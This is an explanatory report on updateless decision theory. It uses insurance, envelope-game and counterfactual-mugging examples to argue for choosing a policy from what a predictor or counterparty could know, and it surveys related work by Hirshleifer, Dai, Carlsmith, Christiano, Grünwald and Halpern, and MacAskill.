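# Choosing a policy from what the predictor or counterparty knew

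## Policies, priors and the question of how much to forget

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, then add up the products. The total is the option's expected value, and the agent takes the option with the highest one. Because the probabilities change as the agent learns things, it must also settle which state of information they should come from. Using everything it knows now usually causes no trouble, but problems arise when another party decides how to treat the agent based on what it expects the agent to do.

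Fire insurance is an everyday example of the difficulty. Suppose a house has a 2% chance of burning down this year, and its owner can pay $100 for cover that pays out $10,000 if it does. The average payout is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, so buying the cover gains the owner $100 on average. (These terms are generous, such as a town might offer if it subsidised cover for its residents. A commercial insurer would charge more than $200 and rely on its customers' dislike of risk.) There is a 98% chance that the owner spends $100 and gets nothing back, but few people would call the purchase a mistake just because there was no fire. Cover is worthless to an owner who knows that there was no fire, and an insurer who already knew of a fire would never have sold it.

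### Acts, policies and updating

An act is what an agent does in one situation, such as paying the premium today. In decision theory, a policy is a plan that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. Insurance contracts, also called policies, are referred to here as "cover". The prior is the probabilities the agent holds before a given piece of information arrives, and updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has learned.

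Suppose, as an illustration, that an inspector checks the wiring before the owner decides, and that the report is either clean or bad. Bad reports go to 80% of the houses that will burn this year and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 houses, 20 will burn, and 16 of those get a bad report and 4 a clean one. Of the 980 that will not burn, 196 get a bad report and 784 a clean one. An owner with a clean report should put the chance of fire at 4 in 788, about 0.5%, and one with a bad report at 16 in 212, about 7.5%. The same cover is now worth about $51 to the first owner and about $755 to the second.

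With two possible reports and two possible acts, the owner has four policies. Their expected values, computed from the prior, depend on how the insurer behaves. It might sell to anyone who asks, or it might be unable to see the report but know its customers well, and offer cover only to owners it expects to buy whichever report they get. Insurers have good reason to want such customers, since otherwise their buyers would be the owners with bad wiring.

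| Policy | Average premium | Average payout | Net value if the insurer sells to anyone | Net value if the insurer sells only to those it expects to buy either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy after either report | $100.00 | $200.00 | +$100.00 | +$100.00 |
| Buy only after a bad report | $21.20 | $160.00 | +$138.80 | $0 |
| Buy only after a clean report | $78.80 | $40.00 | −$38.80 | $0 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

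If the insurer sells to anyone, the best policy is to buy only after a bad report. An owner would do the same without comparing policies, by reading the report, updating on it and picking the better act. The two methods agree because a policy's expected value is the average of its value in each situation, weighted by the probability of that situation. As long as the situations do not affect one another, choosing the best act in each one gives the best policy.

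The selective insurer breaks that independence, because the offer an owner receives with a bad report depends on what the same owner would have done with a clean one. The best policy to choose before seeing the report is now to buy either way. But an owner who follows that policy after receiving a clean report and an offer of cover pays $100 for something worth $51, which looks like a plain loss at that point.

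### What early information does to a bargain

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives a related result from economics about insurance and news. In its example, people trade claims to corn when the future holds one of two states, such as a plentiful year or a lean one, and each claim is good in only one of them. Someone due a lot of corn in one state and little in the other can reduce their risk by swapping claims. If an announcement reveals the true state before the market opens, claims on the other state become worthless and people can no longer make these swaps. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people, who would give up some average income for less variation, would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

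The result depends on timing, since news that comes out after people have traded does them no harm. The result also weakens when people produce things as well as exchange them, because early news then lets them choose better investments. In the later model of *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens the insurance they can buy from one another.

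It also matters who has the information. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, where all the traders start out alike, one trader who secretly learns the state in advance raises his expected utility (a measure of how well off he expects to be) from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, the figure stays at 9.54. Likewise, in the fire case, an owner who secretly knew that no fire was coming would save $100. Insurance breaks down when the other side of the deal has the knowledge. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, notes that Jacques Drèze had the idea before Hirshleifer, although economists call it the Hirshleifer effect, and illustrates it with a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of those interviewed, 57% declined a free genetic test, and the possibility of losing health insurance was among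 the reasons they listed.

Hirshleifer's traders want to delay the news. The owner with the clean report already has the news, but the insurer still does not, so the owner has to decide whether to act on it.

### Updateless choice

Under the two best-known decision theories, the answer is yes. In causal decision theory, an agent picks the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value on the assumption that the agent performs it. Philosophers dispute whether evidential decision theory is sound, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, defend it against David Lewis's charge that it recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. The dispute makes no difference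 to the owner, because in both theories the agent starts from its current probabilities. Given a clean report and an offer, buying has an expected value of −$49 and refusing has an expected value of zero.

Before the report, an owner who reasons this way would gladly sign a promise to buy whether or not the report is clean. Without that promise, the owner will refuse after a clean report, and an insurer who foresees this will make no offer. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, calls this pattern dynamic inconsistency, meaning that in some cases the agent would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment if it could commit itself early.

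An updateless agent avoids the inconsistency by choosing its policy by expected value under the prior and then following that policy in whatever situation arises. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He described a program that has access to its own source code and to a string X of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Dai's first version evaluated outputs one at a time. He later changed it to evaluate whole policies, because outputs chosen separately may not fit together. In the selective insurer case, for example, being willing to buy after a clean report earns the owner nothing unless the owner would also buy after a bad one.

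McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised procedure as a short formula. Let f be a policy, a mapping from possible inputs to outputs. For each f the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events E, U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent gives to E on the supposition that it follows f. In the insurance case, one E would be "clean report, premium paid, no fire". The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest total, and this calculation uses no input at all. Only then does it look at the input X that it has received, and it returns f*(X).

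Despite the name, an updateless agent still learns and can act on what it learns. When the insurer sells to anyone, the best policy under the prior is to buy only after a bad report, so an updateless owner reads the report and acts on it like any other owner. The owner stops responding to the report only when the insurer is selective, and it does so because it has compared all four policies and found that not responding is best.

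Whether the owner *ought* to buy after a clean report is disputed. The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring to take the one that brings most, and updateless agents sometimes violate it. The owner is not certain about the fire, but the principle would apply in full a year later if the house were intact and the premium still unpaid. A defender of buying can reply that the insurer makes no offer to owners who refuse. But the owner who gains from the offer is largely the one who might have had a bad report. The forum essay *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which the agent who chooses updatelessly also gains from those in which the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes in. Buying with a clean report is largely of the second kind, so the claim that it has the higher expected value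 depends entirely on the prior.

Part of this dispute may be about words. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has observed that everyone agrees it is better to be the sort of person who keeps to such plans, and that anyone who can bind themselves in advance should do so. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether to call the final act rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having.

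### From which position?

A harder question is which prior to use. Suppose that the insurer sells only to people who would buy whatever sort of house they had and whichever report came back. The owner once knew nothing about the house, and would then have put the chance of fire at 0.8%. Then the owner learned that the frame is old timber, which raised the chance to 2%. Then the clean report came in and lowered it to 0.5%. Take the policy of buying in every case and compute what it is worth to this owner at each stage (again with figures worked out here):

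- Before the owner knew about the timber, it was worth $80 − $100 = −$20.
- After that, but before the report, it was worth $200 − $100 = +$100.
- After the report, it was worth about $51 − $100 = −$49.

The verdict goes from no to yes and back to no, even though the owner, the insurer and the policy stay the same. The advice to "choose the policy that was best beforehand" is incomplete until someone specifies how long beforehand.

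Carlsmith argues that views on which you follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to rely on some epistemic position, a state of knowledge and ignorance from which to judge policies, and that it is unclear why it should be one position rather than another. You could go back to childhood, but you knew less then and may have held beliefs that you now reject, and few people would want to be bound by a plan they made at that age. You could go back to before you were born, but then you would have to decide whether that unborn self knows any logic.

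Rewinding may not lead to the position you need, because there may never have been a time when you knew what you are meant to remember but not what you are meant to forget. If the inspector's report had come in the spring and the owner had heard the insurer's terms only in the summer, the owner would never have known the terms without also knowing the report. Updateless choice would then ask the owner to judge policies from a state of information that nobody has ever been in. Carlsmith adds that even once you have settled on a position, it can be very hard to tell which policy would be best from there.

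In *Coherent Care* (2026), Abram Demski, who has written at length on updateless decision theory, locates the gap elsewhere. He treats a decision problem as something that takes in a way of deciding and returns a result, so that ways of deciding can be compared by their results. He argues that the updateless way of deciding achieves the best average result if the agent's probabilities match those of the problem. But the best way of deciding varies between problems because it depends on the prior, which the agent has to supply. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this difficulty, since their recommendations depend only on what the agent believes at the moment of choice.

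Demski thinks that having to choose a prior is a small problem for an agent that has one built in, as many theoretical models of agents do. It is a real problem for a homeowner, because the insurer's terms give a premium and a payout but don't settle whether the owner should reason from a probability of 0.8%, 2% or 0.5%.

An agent doesn't have to update on everything or on nothing, and there are many ways to take some facts into account and set others aside. The insurance example suggests how to choose among them, because the owner's difficulty comes from what the insurer could and could not see. If the insurer had read the report, it would have refused to sell at $100 to anyone with bad wiring, and an owner with a clean report would have gained nothing by buying.

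People who discuss updateless choice, mostly in forum posts and comments, have proposed roughly that you should choose your policy as if you knew only what the counterparty could take into account when it decided how to treat you. The counterparty is the party whose treatment of you depends on what it expects you to do. The heuristic has no standard name, so this report calls it "the counterparty rule".

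## The rule stated exactly, and when it matches full policy choice

An agent that follows the counterparty rule sets aside whatever the counterparty could not take into account. It still needs probabilities for those things, either its own or the counterparty's. Which probabilities it uses affects whether the rule leads to the same acts as picking a whole policy from the full prior. A small game worked out here shows how.

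A predictor prepares an envelope and hands it to an agent, who then tosses a fair coin that the predictor never sees. On heads, the agent keeps whatever is in the envelope. On tails, the agent returns it unopened and chooses whether to pay the predictor $100. The predictor always correctly predicts whether the agent would pay on tails, and it puts money in the envelope only if it expects payment. The amount is $10,000 if a public fact W holds, for example that it rained yesterday, and $50 if it does not. W had even odds beforehand, and both parties learn whether it holds before the predictor prepares the envelope.

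An agent that updates on everything refuses on tails, because by then it gains nothing by paying the $100. The predictor foresees this and leaves the envelope empty, so the agent gets nothing however the coin lands.

### The parts of the problem

A world, w, is a complete description of everything that neither party chooses. The game has four worlds, since W can hold or fail and the coin can land either way, and the prior P gives each a probability of ¼. The agent's information in a world, I(w), is what it knows when it acts, which here is both W and the coin. The counterparty's information, C(w), is what it could condition on when it settled how to treat the agent. The predictor's C is W alone. (Which moment counts as settling is a separate problem, and counterfactual mugging brings it out.)

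Write π for a policy, so that π(I(w)) is the act it prescribes in w. The response R(c, π) is what the counterparty does when its information is c and it expects policy π. The payoff U(w, a, r) is what the agent gets in world w from act a and response r. The expected value of a policy under the full prior is then

EV(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π(I(w)), R(C(w), π)),

where the sum runs over all worlds. Full policy choice means picking the π with the highest total.

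A policy covers only acts that are still up to the agent. Barnett gives an example in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis that defends choosing policies by their causal effects. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off, and you can't remember whether you did. Last year the best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If you now assign probability p to having preregistered, the expected gain from joining is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so joining pays only if p is above one half. Whether you preregistered is now a fact about the world, so it belongs in w, not π.

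Choosing among whole policies is the natural benchmark because, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes, an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on all its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always act as if it were selecting policies. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows that an agent cannot, in general, do without policies by allowing, on seeing tails, that it might be a copy inside the predictor's calculation, whose choice determines what goes into the envelope. It proves that in some problems causal decision theory does not support the one policy that is best from the prior, under any theory of such "where am I?" beliefs that meets certain conditions.

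### Whose probabilities?

"Use the counterparty's knowledge as your prior" could mean three things:

- The agent conditions its own probabilities on C and picks the policy with the highest EV(π | c) = Σ P(w | c) · U(w, π(I(w)), R(c, π)).
- The agent adopts the counterparty's own probabilities, Q, and uses Q(w | c) in place of P(w | c).
- The agent keeps its full prior and lets C enter only through the response, which is the formula for EV(π) above.

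People sometimes confuse reasoning about how the predictor chose its question with reasoning from the predictor's state of ignorance. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant suggested the first, and another took this to mean the second and asked what could justify it. The agent would have to give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, only because the predictor thought that world likely. If the agent's prior probability for that world is one in a million, it pays about $10 for an expected gain of $1.

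The participant who made the suggestion then partly withdrew it, but added that the predictor's beliefs do matter in another way. A predictor that searches for complicated false statements and offers deals on them will offer only bad deals, and an agent should take that into account. But this is a fact about the predictor's behavior, so it can go into the description of the worlds and the response, and the agent can still weigh the results by its own probabilities.

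From here on, "the counterparty rule" means that the agent conditions its own probabilities on C. Using the counterparty's probabilities instead gives the same answer if the two share a prior, but can give a different one otherwise.

### Why updating on C costs nothing

The counterparty rule and full policy choice always agree if four conditions hold:

- The agent knows C when it acts.
- The response depends only on C and on the part of the policy for situations compatible with C.
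- The payoff in a world depends only on the act and the response in that world.
- The agent uses one prior throughout, and reaches P(w | c) from P(w) by ordinary updating.

The proof starts by sorting the worlds according to what the counterparty knows in them. Every world has exactly one value of C, and P(w) = P(c) · P(w | c) for the worlds where C = c, so

EV(π) = Σ P(c) · EV(π | c),

where the sum now runs over the possible values of C. The value of a policy under the full prior is the average of its values from each of the counterparty's possible positions.

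Because the agent knows C when it acts, each information state it might be in is compatible with only one value of C. The policy therefore splits into parts, with one part, π_c, for each value c. The agent's choice of one part doesn't restrict its choice of the others.

Now look at a single term, EV(π | c). The acts in it all come from π_c, the response in it depends only on c and π_c, and the payoffs depend on nothing else in the policy. So the term is a function of π_c alone, which we can write V_c(π_c), and

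EV(π) = Σ P(c) · V_c(π_c).

Changing one part of the policy changes one term and leaves the rest alone. The total is therefore as high as possible exactly when every term is as high as possible (apart from terms with P(c) = 0, which add nothing). The best whole policy consists of the best policy for each value of C, and an agent that updates on C and then picks the best policy from there will do what the best whole policy prescribes. ∎

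In the envelope game, an agent that knows W holds, and sets aside the coin, values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. If W fails, the figure is ½ × $50 − ½ × $100 = −$25. So under the counterparty rule the agent pays when W holds and refuses when it does not. Full policy choice means comparing all four policies for what to do on tails:

| Policy on tails | Value if W holds | Value if W fails | Value under the full prior |
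|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whether or not W holds | $4,950 | −$25 | $2,462.50 |
| Pay only if W holds | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Pay only if W fails | $0 | −$25 | −$12.50 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is again to pay only if W holds, which is worth $2,475. An agent that forgets W so thoroughly that its policy can't respond to it pays every time and does $12.50 worse on average.

The proof also partly answers the worry about how far back to go. If the agent rewinds past W to an earlier position, it will find the same best act for its situation, provided that its present probabilities come from the earlier ones by updating and the other conditions hold. So it doesn't have to find the exact moment when it knew exactly what the counterparty knew. The proof doesn't cover a childhood prior full of beliefs the agent has since rejected, because no amount of ordinary updating leads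 from that prior to what the agent believes now.

### Linked situations

Each condition does some work, and small changes to the game show how much.

Suppose first that the agent never learns W. It then cannot condition on the predictor's information, and it cannot pay in one case and refuse in the other. Its only policies are to pay on tails, worth $2,462.50, or to refuse, worth nothing. It should pay, and it gets this answer by averaging over what the predictor might have known. (Matters get harder when there are several counterparties and the agent doesn't know what each of them knew.)

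Suppose the agent again knows W, but the predictor now fills the envelope only for agents who would pay on tails whether or not W holds. The predictor's response when W holds then depends on what the agent would do if W failed. Paying in both cases is worth $2,462.50, and no other policy is worth more than zero. But when W fails, an agent that conditions on W still values paying at −$25 and refuses. The predictor knows this and leaves every envelope empty. If the agent nevertheless pays when W holds, expecting that it would also pay if W failed, it pays $100 in one world out of four and gets nothing back, an average loss of $25.

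The agent's choice at one value of C can change its payoff at another, even if it doesn't change the predictor's response there. Suppose we add to the original predictor case a sponsor who gives $20, in every world, to any agent who would pay on tails whether or not W holds. When W fails, paying is worth −$25 + $20 = −$5 from the predictor's position, so the agent refuses. Under the full prior, always paying is worth $2,462.50 + $20 = $2,482.50, which beats the $2,475 from paying only when W holds. By refusing, the agent also loses the sponsor's $20 in the worlds where W holds.

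In all of these cases, what the agent would do under one value of C affects what it gets under another. The fix is to group situations by these effects instead of by C. Two situations are linked if the counterparty's response or the agent's payoff in one depends on what the agent would do in the other. The agent starts with its current situation, adds every situation linked to it, then every situation linked to those, and continues until there are none left to add. It then conditions its probabilities on being somewhere in that set, chooses the best policy for the whole set, and carries out the act that policy prescribes for its current situation.

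The same proof works with linked sets in place of values of C. The agent always knows which linked set it is in, because each state of its information belongs to exactly one. In the original game, heads and tails form one set when W holds and another when it fails, so the repaired rule and the counterparty rule agree. With the picky predictor, all four situations form a single set, so the agent should not update even on W. If an insurer sells to anyone who asks, no situation is linked to any other, so the owner can update on everything.

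This also determines which probability the homeowner in the last section should use. That insurer's terms link every kind of house and both reports, so the owner should start from the 0.8% chance of fire and decline. If the insurer had known about the old timber and cared only about what owners of timber houses do after each report, the linked set would have been timber houses with either report. The owner should then start from 2% and buy.

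Game theorists have a closely related idea called strategic relevance, which Koller and Milch introduced. One decision is strategically relevant to another if changing only the rule for the first can stop a rule that was best for the second from being best. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) use the idea in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* to study games drawn as graphs, with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. In their example, a worker who is by nature hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a hiring algorithm that can't observe temperament decides whether to offer a job. If lazy workers also take degrees, a degree is no evidence of hard work, and the hard-working graduate's prospects suffer. The lazy worker's choice and the hard-working worker's offer are linked in the sense defined above.

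Under the condition in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), part of such a game can be solved on its own only if it includes every variable whose mechanism (its decision rule or its table of probabilities) might affect the best rule for a decision inside it. Koller and Milch also found a test for relevance that needs only the graph. If the test finds no connection, there is none, so it is safe to treat the decisions separately. If it finds one, the connection matters for some probabilities and payoffs, but perhaps not for those in the case at hand.

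### Without a single prior

The agent's prior can differ from the counterparty's without harming the proof, since the counterparty's beliefs enter only through its response. The case of an agent with no single prior is harder. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) considers agents who have a set of probability distributions and choose the option with the best worst case. It describes the worst case as the move of an opponent, a bookie, who picks a distribution from the set.

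A standard example has two fair coin tosses, where the second may depend on the first in any way. Suppose someone offers you a bet that wins $3 if the second toss is heads and loses $1 if it is tails (the stakes are illustrative). Before either toss, every distribution in the set gives the second toss an even chance of heads, so the bet has an expected value of $1 under all of them, and you should plan to accept it whatever the first toss shows. Once you have seen the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is now a sure loss of $1, so you refuse.

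Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by what the bookie knew. The plan to accept is right if the bookie had to fix the relation between the tosses before the first one landed, and the later refusal is right if the bookie could choose it after seeing the first toss. An agent therefore has to ask which opponent it is protecting itself against, much as an agent under the counterparty rule asks what the counterparty knew. The parallel is not exact because the bookie picks the odds and does not reward or punish the agent for a policy it foresees. This is why Grünwald and Halpern find no conflict when the set contains only one distribution. With a predictor, one distribution is enough to produce a conflict, as the envelope game shows.

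They also test a rule much like the counterparty rule, in which you condition on less than you have seen. You group the possible observations into cells, and when you observe x, you update only on the fact that the observation was in x's cell. Ignoring the observation is the special case with one cell. Using a variant of the Monty Hall problem (the game show puzzle about switching doors), they show that when a bookie moves before the observation, sometimes no grouping gives the best decision. So for an agent with a set of probabilities, there may be no right amount to ignore. Planning ahead does agree with updating if the set is "rectangular", which means roughly that the probabilities following one observation can combine freely with those following another. The bookie's options then split up by observation, as the agent's policy splits up by C in the proof above. The set for the two tosses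 isn't rectangular, because if the second toss always matches the first after heads, it must also match after tails, or the second toss would not be fair.

### Christiano's simpler rule

The researcher Paul Christiano describes a simpler way to take a counterparty's expectations into account in his essay *Integrity for consequentialists*. He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that picking an option "causes everyone to know" that he is the kind of person who picks it. If a friend has told him a secret and he is thinking of passing it on, he considers what would have happened if the friend had known that he would. Usually, the friend would never have told him. He has already heard the secret, but he decides as if he did not yet know whether the friend would share it.

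Christiano argues that the pretence is a good approximation. People base their expectations of you on past dealings with you and people like you, your reputation, their reasoning about you, and your manner. Your choice causes or correlates with each of these, and the influences add up to 100% of what people expect. Replacing them all with one imaginary influence should lead to much the same decisions.

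In the terms used here, Christiano assumes a response R that tracks the agent's policy perfectly. Suppose that hearing a friend's secret is worth $100 to you, passing it on is worth another $30, and your friend has a chance q of foreseeing a betrayal and keeping quiet. Betrayal is then worth $130 × (1 − q), which is less than the $100 from keeping the secret once q is above about 23%. Assuming perfect tracking therefore gives the right answer if your friend is a moderately good judge of character, but the wrong one, by the standard of your own gain, if your friend has no idea what you will do. Christiano replies that such friends are rarer than they seem, since people make up for a low chance of catching someone by reacting more strongly when they do. If Alice has a 5% chance of detecting bad behaviour, he expects her to draw a conclusion about ten times as strong as if the chance were 50%.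 One commenter objected that he had not shown his version of integrity to be the best rule of thumb, because in practice people earn trust by following ordinary social norms.

Christiano gives examples where the pretence fails. If he and a friend are trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he can't assume his friend will pick 17 just because he does. Writing out R shows that the friend's pick doesn't respond to his. He also wouldn't bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being arbitrarily vindictive guarantees there will be no invasion. For hard cases like these, he falls back on updateless decision theory.

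His rule also sets aside less than the counterparty rule does. Read literally, it has the agent forget what the other party did but keep everything else it knows. In the selective insurer example, suppose the owner has a clean report. If the owner pretends not to know whether the insurer will make an offer but remembers the report, buying still looks like a loss of $49, so the owner refuses. Under the counterparty rule, the owner also sets aside the report, because the insurer could not see it, and buys.

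Six years later, in a comment under the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it but was more hesitant about retaliation. The essay had allowed for harming people who had wronged him, even when this did no direct good. He was now mostly unwilling to do that unless they had opted in, for instance by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

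## Counterfactual mugging: at which moment the predictor's ignorance counts

The predictor in the envelope game never sees the coin, so its information about the coin never changes. In counterfactual mugging, the best-known test of updateless choice, the predictor tosses the coin itself and knows how it landed before it speaks to you. To apply the counterparty rule there, you have to decide at which moment the predictor's information counts.

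### Nesov's case

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a being that can predict people's decisions and never lies. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It adds that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never see Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

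Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing.

If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying the cheaper option on tails. Nesov rules this out by having Omega turn up only after the coin has landed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so you might also pay to benefit a counterpart who saw heads. Nesov removes this reason by having the coin land the same way in nearly every branch, so there are almost no such counterparts.

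Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should refuse because you already know the coin landed tails, but an updateless agent pays. As with the homeowner's clean report, the dispute is over whether someone who made no commitment in advance should pay once asked.

### When Omega settled the terms

Omega could count as settling how to treat you either when it adopts the terms of the deal or when it later carries them out by asking for money or handing it over. The counterparty rule leads to opposite choices depending on which moment counts.

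- When Omega carries out the terms, it has seen the coin. You then have nothing to set aside, paying is worth −$100, and you refuse.
- When Omega adopts the terms, it may not have tossed the coin yet. In that case you set the coin aside, paying is worth $4,950, and you pay.

Nesov's wording doesn't make clear whether Omega adopted its procedure before or after the coin toss. Omega tossed the coin and "given that the coin came up tails, it decided to ask you", which sounds like a decision made after the toss. But Omega is also honest and insists that it really would have paid on heads, which sounds like a procedure already in place. In Carlsmith's version, Omega clearly commits to the terms before she learns the fact that decides the matter. That fact is a digit of pi instead of a coin toss, which raises difficulties of its own. The stakes are $1,000 against $1 million, so given what Omega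 knew when she committed, the policy of paying is worth $499,500 in expectation.

A reader of Nesov's post offered a more homely version. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Readers who replied said that you should pay, one of them on the ground that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. That reasoning relies on what Bob knew at the time of the purchase, even though he knows much more by the time he asks for the money. If he had picked a losing ticket off the pavement and then asked you for $100, nobody would think you owed him anything. (The comparison is loose. Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth something, and he might have given you the prize even if he thought you would never repay him for a losing ticket.)

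One reason to use what Omega knew when it adopted the terms, rather than what it knows when it pays, is that the later date breaks a condition of the proof that the counterparty rule agrees with full policy choice. The proof requires the counterparty's response to depend only on its information and on what you would do in situations compatible with that information. If the coin lands heads, Omega knows this when it pays, yet it pays you according to what you would have done on tails.

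The idea of linked situations gives the same answer without requiring you to know when Omega made its decision. What you receive on heads depends on what you would do on tails, so the two are linked, and you should choose a policy for both together. You only need to know whether Omega would have paid you on heads for being someone who pays on tails.

The two methods can still give different answers. Nesov's coin is deterministic, and a being that can predict your decisions might well be able to predict a coin. Suppose Omega foresaw tails before it adopted the terms, but would have adopted and kept the same terms if it had foreseen heads. Under the counterparty rule you refuse, because Omega already knew the outcome when it adopted the terms. But Omega's payment on heads still depends on what you would do on tails. An updateless agent therefore still pays, because half of its prior probability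 goes to worlds where Omega foresees heads and hands over $10,000.

The predictor's ignorance is therefore a proxy, usually a good one, for whether its behaviour on heads depended on yours on tails. Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails can promise a fortune on heads without risking any money, so the promise is poor evidence that they would have paid.

### Offers made up after the toss

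An opportunist might toss a coin, see tails, and only then think of the deal. If the coin had landed heads, he would have walked away. No policy of yours could have earned you anything from him, so you should refuse, as the updateless agent does.

Under Nesov's post, readers invented requests of this sort with higher stakes. One had Omega say that on heads it might have explained how to build a friendly superintelligence, and that it must now ask you to murder 15 people. Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest blocks made-up offers, but outside a thought experiment you would have to judge how likely the story was. Suppose you give probability r to the terms having been in place before the toss, and the rest to an opportunist who asks on tails and does nothing on heads. The policy of paying is then worth

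r × ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $5,000r − $50,

which is positive once r is above 1%. (This calculation and the ones that follow in this part are worked out here.) An agent who can't tell which kind of stranger it has met should therefore pay at fairly long odds, provided it would pay a genuine Omega at all.

Another reader imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you have a chance p of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so you should pay if p is below about 33%. One reader said p should drop to almost nothing once Omega is standing in front of you, and another objected that an updateless agent can't use that fact. If you look for links, the objector is right to keep No-mega in the sum, because its gift depends on what you would do if Omega asked. But p is then the probability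 you gave to No-mega beforehand, and you needn't have thought No-mega as likely as Omega.

Omega might also have had partial knowledge. Say that before adopting the terms it saw a signal, such as a forecast from a physicist, that matches the coin with probability s whichever way the coin lands. The signal pointed to tails, and you know this. With a fair coin, the chance of heads from Omega's position was 1 − s, so paying is worth

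(1 − s) × $10,000 − s × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100s.

| Accuracy of the signal (s) | Chance of heads when the signal points to tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | +$4,950 |
| 0.8 | 20% | +$1,920 |
| 0.99 | 1% | +$1 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| 1 | 0% | −$100 |

The value reaches zero at s = 100/101, or about 0.9901. You should still pay even if Omega is 99% sure of tails, because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

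These figures assume that, on heads, Omega would look at what you would have done on tails after the same signal. If Omega instead rewards only people who would hand over the $100 whichever signal they got, you should pay even at an accuracy of 0.995, because refusing after one signal would also lose you the reward after the other. You should also pay if you never learn the signal, since your policy then can't vary with it. The signal points to heads as often as to tails, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average at any accuracy. At 0.995, for example, paying is worth $9,949.50 after a signal for heads and −$49.50 after a signal for tails, which average $4,950.

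### A card game with the same structure

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob knows how Alice plays, but he can't see the card unless she shows it.

Alice would like to show every low card, since Bob then says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she does that, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. When she hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents so that she loses less when the card is high, as you give up $100 on tails for the sake of heads.

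Bob never sees a hidden card, so there is no need to ask when he was ignorant. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it to Nesov's case for a different reason. In Nesov's case, Omega seems to be playing a trick on you, whereas Alice sets up the whole situation herself to keep a secret.

Partial knowledge also affects the card game differently from the mugging. Suppose Alice has a nervous habit that points to a low card with accuracy s, and both players notice it. If she always hides her card, Bob says 1 − s and she loses (1 − s)² dollars. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those and a dollar on the rest, for an average of 1 − s. Hiding is better at every accuracy short of certainty, because hiding a low card costs her less as Bob becomes surer that it is low. Omega, by contrast, asks for $100 however sure it is of tails.

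### The objection from certain loss

Many philosophers would say this arithmetic is irrelevant because you know the coin landed tails. MacAskill (2019) makes the objection precise in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible decision theory must respect. Under this principle, you should choose the act with the best outcome when you are certain what each act will bring. In Nesov's case you have that certainty, because you know how the coin landed and that Omega is honest, so paying $100 violates the principle.

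MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory, a relative of updateless choice in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever anyone runs it. His example has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right. MacAskill says that under functional decision theory you should take Left, and he finds this much less plausible than anything rival theories imply. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise calls the theory's advice "insane" in several cases, including a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

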